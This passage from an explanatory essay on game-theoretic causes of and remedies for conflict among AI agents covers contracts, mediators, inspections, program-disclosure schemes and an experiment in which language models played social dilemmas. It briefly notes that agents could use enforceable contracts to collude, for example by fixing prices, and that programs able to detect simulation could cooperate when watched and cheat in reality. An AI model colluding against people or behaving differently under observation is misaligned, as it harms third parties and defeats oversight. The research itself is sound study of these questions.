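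Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can respond to what they see. A firm that knows its rival will quickly notice any acceleration has less reason to accelerate. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns it is in a close race can respond only by cutting corners. Learning how capable a rival is can therefore intensify a race, while seeing promptly whether the rival is speeding up can help restrain it.

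Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers an AI company that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after finding solid evidence of it. The warning helps people prepare, but it also suggests to a competitor that the company has made progress, so the competitor may make its next investment sooner. If the company publishes only to reduce the risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings still lower that risk overall, because the company would keep quiet if they didn't. Paying companies for warnings can undo this benefit, because a larger payment leads to more warnings and makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Ding finds that paying for warnings reduces accidents only if the company itself has little to lose from one, and that even then the payment should be limited.

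## Remedies and their limits

A remedy for conflict has to match its cause. Fines and contracts can remove the temptation to defect in a social dilemma, while subsidies, mediators and inspections deal with private information.

### Sanctions and contracts

Selfish agents would leave it to others to punish free riders, but an outside authority could do it instead. Baumann simulated such an authority, a planning agent that watched programs learn to play simple social dilemmas and gave them extra rewards or penalties. The programs usually learned to defect without the planner, but they learned to cooperate in every game when it was present. After Baumann switched the planner off, cooperation lasted in some games. The others needed continued intervention, although smaller rewards or penalties were enough over time.

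Theory suggests that the games differ because two hunters who are both going after the stag have no reason to stop when the rewards end, whereas the factories' temptation to pollute returns as soon as the fines stop. Temporary rewards are therefore enough for the hunters. An enforcer must also be able to tell what each agent did. If it can observe only the state of the river, it will fine innocent factories in years when bad weather makes the river worse.

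The factories could instead sign a contract under which a factory that dumps while the other treats its waste pays the other 2.5. Each would then end with 2.5, instead of 5 for the one that dumps and 0 for the other. Treating would be the better choice whatever the other factory does, because it brings 3 rather than 2.5 if the other treats, and 2.5 rather than 1 if the other dumps. If both treat, neither pays.

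This works because the contract takes effect only if both accept it. Promises that each factory can make alone are less useful. A could promise to pay B 1.1 for treating its waste while A dumps. B would treat, because 1.1 is more than the 1 it gets when both dump. A would keep 3.9, which is more than the 3 it gets when both treat, so each factory would rather make this kind of offer than one that leads to full cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Jackson and Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

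A contract also needs an enforcer who can make the loser pay, facts that the enforcer can check, and agents with something to lose. Working out good terms can be difficult too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied how an agent should choose both a strategy to commit to and payments that depend on the outcome. They found fast methods for some kinds of games but proved that other cases are NP-hard, which means the calculation probably becomes impractical as the game grows.

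### How language models use these mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models would take advantage of such arrangements. Six models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game for three, a game in which an investor has to trust a partner to share the returns, and a pricing game in which each of two players gains by going slightly below the other's price. The prompt told every model to maximise its own points. The researchers compared the plain games with four changes to the rules:

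- The same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- Players met a new partner every round and saw what that partner had done recently. In one version, they also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done.
- Players could hand their decision to a mediator, whose rules everyone knew in advance.
- Players could agree to a contract that set payments for particular actions.

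The models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use. A good mediator would treat both factories' waste if both handed over the decision, but if only one did, it would dump that factory's waste. A factory could then safely hand over the decision, because it would never end up treating its waste while the other dumped.

In the table, 0 per cent means that players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100 per cent what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned most. The researchers didn't run this simulation for reputation.

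| Change to the game | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The margins of error of neighbouring rows often overlap, so the exact order is less certain than the gap between top and bottom. The last column shows that users who copied success spread cooperation, rather than driving it out as they did in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, because the new rules made cooperation the more profitable choice.

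Reputation did poorly, even though it can in theory support full cooperation. The models punished partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one without a record. A longer record didn't help, perhaps because models handle long histories badly.

Contracts may have done better because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. At least one proposal usually won everyone's approval, and the players then nearly always accepted the winning contract. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model handed their decisions to a mediator less reliably.

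These contracts were enforced automatically, and the mediators always followed their own rules. Real agents would need somebody to build a system with those properties. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, since an agent that expects the others to reject a contract gains nothing by accepting it. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents could use the same tools to collude against everyone else. Firms, for example, could use an enforceable contract to fix prices.

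### Subsidies and larger markets

When private information blocks a trade, a subsidy from an outsider can help. In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller with limits between 0 and 1, an average subsidy of 1/6 per pair would allow every beneficial trade to go through.

A smaller subsidy is better value. By the same mathematics, a subsidy of 0.064 per pair would allow every trade worth at least 1/8 and raise the share of the gains captured from 84 to 96 per cent. Capturing the last 4 per cent would cost another 0.103, because the remaining trades are worth little, but allowing them makes it more expensive to keep traders honest in all the others.

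Subsidies can also attract fraud. In the procedure behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, the mediator charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. A colluding buyer and seller could report a value of 1 and a cost of 0. The mediator would then owe them 1, even if the object was worthless to both.

Competition can reduce misrepresentation without a subsidy, because one trader among many has little influence on the price and so has little reason to bid below or ask above what a good is worth to them. But this requires partners who can replace one another, and two states that dispute a border can't settle it with anyone else. Adding buyers also wouldn't restore trade in used cars if none of them could tell a good car from a bad one.

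### Mediators who keep secrets

A mediator without money can still control who learns what. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models a dispute over a prize worth 1 in which each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. In an example using the paper's formulas, each side is strong with probability 0.4, and a fight destroys a fifth of the prize. Equally matched sides each expect 0.4 from a fight. When a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side expects 0.6 and the weak side expects 0.2.

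The mediator meets each side alone, asks whether it is strong, and then proposes a division that either side can reject.

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.6 for the strong side 75% of the time, and an even split otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes an even split 37.5% of the time, and otherwise gives up, so they fight |

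A weak side that reports honestly expects a payoff of 0.47. If it claimed to be strong, it would get more from weak opponents but might have to fight a strong one. Its expected payoff would still be 0.47, so it has no reason to lie.

A strong side would reject an even split if it knew that its opponent was weak, because a fight would bring it 0.6. The mediator doesn't reveal the opponent's strength. When a strong side hears a proposal of an even split, its opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak, so a fight is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the split, and the strong side may as well accept.

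This keeps the peace 90 per cent of the time, as often as an arbitrator with the power to impose a settlement could. Direct talks achieve 87 per cent at best, and the figure falls to 60 per cent if the two sides reveal nothing. When a side admits weakness in direct talks, a strong opponent learns of it and insists on 0.6. This makes admitting weakness less attractive, so strong pairs have to fight more often to deter false claims of strength.

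The mediator must be willing to end the talks. If it always found another compromise, weak sides could claim to be strong at no risk. Hörner and colleagues conclude that mediation is no more effective than direct talks when the mediator can't commit to quitting. The mediator must also keep what it hears confidential. Whether mediation helps also depends on what information is private. Fey and Ramsay found that confidential mediation had no advantage when the two sides were uncertain only about each other's costs of fighting.

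### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections can replace trust in what the other side says. States rarely use them to limit their arms, even though the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on arms in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors also learn other things, such as where a military base is vulnerable. Fear of cheating alone would not explain it, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

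Suppose a treaty divides a prize worth 1 between A and B and forbids B to arm. Secret arming is worth 0.8 to B if it succeeds and 0.2 if inspectors catch it. B could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.5. Attacking B is worth 0.4 to A without inspections, and more after A has inspected B. Each side must get at least as much from the treaty as from breaking it, so the treaty is possible only if what A could get by breaking it and what B could get by breaking it add up to no more than 1.

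| Chance of catching B | B needs | A needs, if inspectors learn little else | Total | A needs, if they learn a lot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

If inspectors learn little besides whether B is arming, a 50 per cent chance of catching B is enough. If they learn a lot more, no level of inspection works, because any inspections strong enough to deter B would also tempt A to attack. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some treaty would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

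Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Outside suspicion of Iraq had some basis, since Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

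Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of large warships, which other countries could monitor through espionage. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods and weapons, so the problem is probably widespread, but the cases don't establish how often it was decisive.

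Software is harder to inspect than ships. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than equally powerful warships, which are large and easy to distinguish from civilian vessels. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states don't want arms control to restrict the civilian ones.

### Programs that disclose on conditions

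Inspections fail in the example because A can't commit to ignoring what it learns. Programs that read each other's code might be able to make that commitment.

Di Giovanni and Clifton start from a solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each factory hands its decision to a program that treats the waste if the other factory's program has identical code, and dumps it otherwise. If both factories submit this program, both treat their waste. If one submitted a different program, the other would dump and the first would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

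They extend this to private information with an example that resembles the inspection problem. In a version with specific numbers, A makes a single demand for part of a prize worth 1. B's army is strong with probability 0.2, and B has a weak point in one of two places. Only B knows whether its army is strong and where the weak point is. A wins a war with probability 0.8 against a weak army and 0.4 against a strong one, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A's best demand is 0.9. A weak B accepts, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.3 and B with 0.5.

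A strong B would like to prove its strength. But inspectors who assessed its army would also find the weak point, and by attacking it A would gain 0.05 and cost B 0.2. B therefore keeps them out, and the war happens. Programs could prevent it in these steps:

1. Both sides settle on a target. If B is strong, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6. If B is weak, A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.1. In both cases A leaves the weak point alone.
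2. Each side hands control to a program that does its part only if the other side's program will do the same.
3. B's program reads A's program, and reveals the private facts only if A's program will stick to the target.
4. A's program uses those facts to divide the prize.
5. If A submits any other program, B's program reveals nothing, and A is back to making its demand without knowing B's strength.

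On average, A gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 from the target, compared with 0.78 from its best uninformed demand. A strong B gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and a weak B gets 0.1 either way. A weak B can't pose as strong, because programs can withhold facts but not falsify them. For the same reason, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to traders with such programs.

Requiring identical code is fragile, because two programs that would make the same decisions may differ in a single line. A program could instead simulate the other and cooperate if the other cooperates. But each program would simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. Di Giovanni and Clifton prevent this by having every program, with a small probability ε, disclose its private information and cooperate without checking. A shared random signal makes the programs do this together. Every chain of simulations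 then ends, and because the last program in the chain cooperates, so do all the others.

The programs must not be able to detect whether they are in a simulation, or they could cooperate in simulation and cheat in reality. The unconditional cooperation also makes them slightly exploitable. A program that cheats can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. When ε is 0.01, this is about 2 per cent of u.

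The construction relies on strong assumptions:

- Each side can confirm that the program it reads is the one that will act.
- Each side can prove its private facts to the other.
- Reading a program doesn't give those facts away before the program agrees to disclose them.
- The agents start from the same probabilities about one another's types and share a source of random numbers.
- They choose the same target.

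Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code from giving secrets away by having copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on forbidden information. They acknowledge that the institutions and AI systems of the time lacked the abilities they assume. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' ways of making commitments may be incompatible.

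The last assumption is also demanding. A target that gave a strong B 0.51 and A 0.49 would prevent the war as well, and A would prefer it. The theory doesn't determine which target the agents should choose.

### Making failure cheaper

Agents that might fail to agree could still limit the damage with a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how agents carry out their strategies that leaves no agent worse off, whatever strategies they had chosen, and in some cases leaves at least one better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines the idea formally for programs that can read each other's code.

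In one equilibrium of the truck drivers' game, each driver insists with probability 2/3 and receives an average payoff of 1.67. If their programs could turn every crash into a scrape, worth 0.5 to each driver instead of 0, and the drivers insisted as often as before, the average would rise to 1.89. But because a scrape is less frightening than a crash, each driver would insist with probability 4/5 in the new equilibrium, and the average would fall to 1.40. The change is a safe improvement only if both programs behave as though a crash were still at stake.

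The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing vast suffering, describes a similar defence against threats. An agent adopts a surrogate goal, such as keeping others from pressing a harmless button, and responds to threats to press the button as it would to threats against what it really values. An extorter can then threaten to press the button, and if the agent refuses to give in and the extorter carries out the threat, nobody is harmed. Like the other schemes for programs, this depends on transparency, because the extorter has to see that the agent treats the two threats alike.

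### Would more capable agents avoid conflict?

Several of these remedies need abilities that advanced AI systems might have, such as proving facts about themselves and binding themselves to agreements. Optimists conclude that sufficiently capable agents would avoid costly conflict on their own, since they could search through more deals and enforce the ones they made. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a forum post, supports this view with examples from nature, arguing that powerful agents with different goals usually come to benefit, avoid or ignore one another.

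Hammond and colleagues, by contrast, expect bargaining failures to persist as AI improves, because these failures come from incentives. Baumann wants researchers to give AI systems methods for cooperating as well as intelligence. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists causes of conflict that could affect even agents that serve their users faithfully, including uncertainty about an opponent's resolve and false alarms that trigger punishment. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines when research on preventing such conflicts would be worthwhile.

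The earlier bargaining example supports the argument from incentives, because a more capable A with the same information would have made the same risky demand. Greater ability would help A only if it let A find out how much B would lose by fighting, and it might equally help B hide this.

Tewolde and colleagues ran a small experiment with real models. Without contracts or mediators, the newer models almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. When these mechanisms were added, GPT-4o earned the least and most of the newer models did well. The more capable models thus cooperated less when defection was rewarded, but were more successful when a mechanism rewarded cooperation. Optimists therefore have to assume that capable agents will build such mechanisms as well as use them. The models wrote their own contracts, but the researchers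 supplied the voting procedure and the enforcement.

The ability to make commitments can itself cause conflict. Suppose two agents would split a prize worth 1 evenly, but each can first bind itself to demand 0.8. If only one does so, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. If both do, they fight and get nothing. In the equilibrium in which both behave alike, each binds itself 60 per cent of the time, so they fight in 36 per cent of cases. Each gets 0.32 on average, compared with 0.5 if neither could commit. An agent that commits first and makes this known gets 0.8, so both have a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before they know what the other has done.

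Conditional commitments could prevent the clash, for example if each agent demanded 0.8 only when the other had made no such demand. But the agents must then agree on what to do instead, and each will favour the rule that suits it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes experiments in which separately trained programs had this kind of problem. One learning algorithm did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but often failed in a game where two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. Attending either concert together counts as cooperation, so being willing to cooperate doesn't determine which one they choose.

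Di Giovanni and Clifton's theorem shows that agents can reach efficient outcomes, and so avoid conflict, despite private information if their powers of proof and commitment are strong enough. Anyone who expects conflict must therefore assume that agents will lack these powers, have incompatible versions of them, or fail to agree on which efficient outcome to aim for. Even then, the argument from incentives shows only that conflict can persist among capable agents, not how often they will fight.

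The examples from nature leave much of the dispute unresolved, because agents can avoid catastrophe and still waste resources. Two states can avoid war for decades while spending resources on arms that a treaty would have saved. Clifton also distinguishes conflict that harms the AI systems from conflict that harms people. Highly capable systems might avoid every conflict they would regret and still destroy things that people value but the systems don't.

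Future AI assistants should understand bargaining better than people do, and the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that they would be better placed to solve these problems. It still gives several reasons not to wait for them. The first advanced systems may not share human goals, so people might never get that help. Even systems that did share them would have to bargain over the design of their successors, and competition might leave them little time to work out how.
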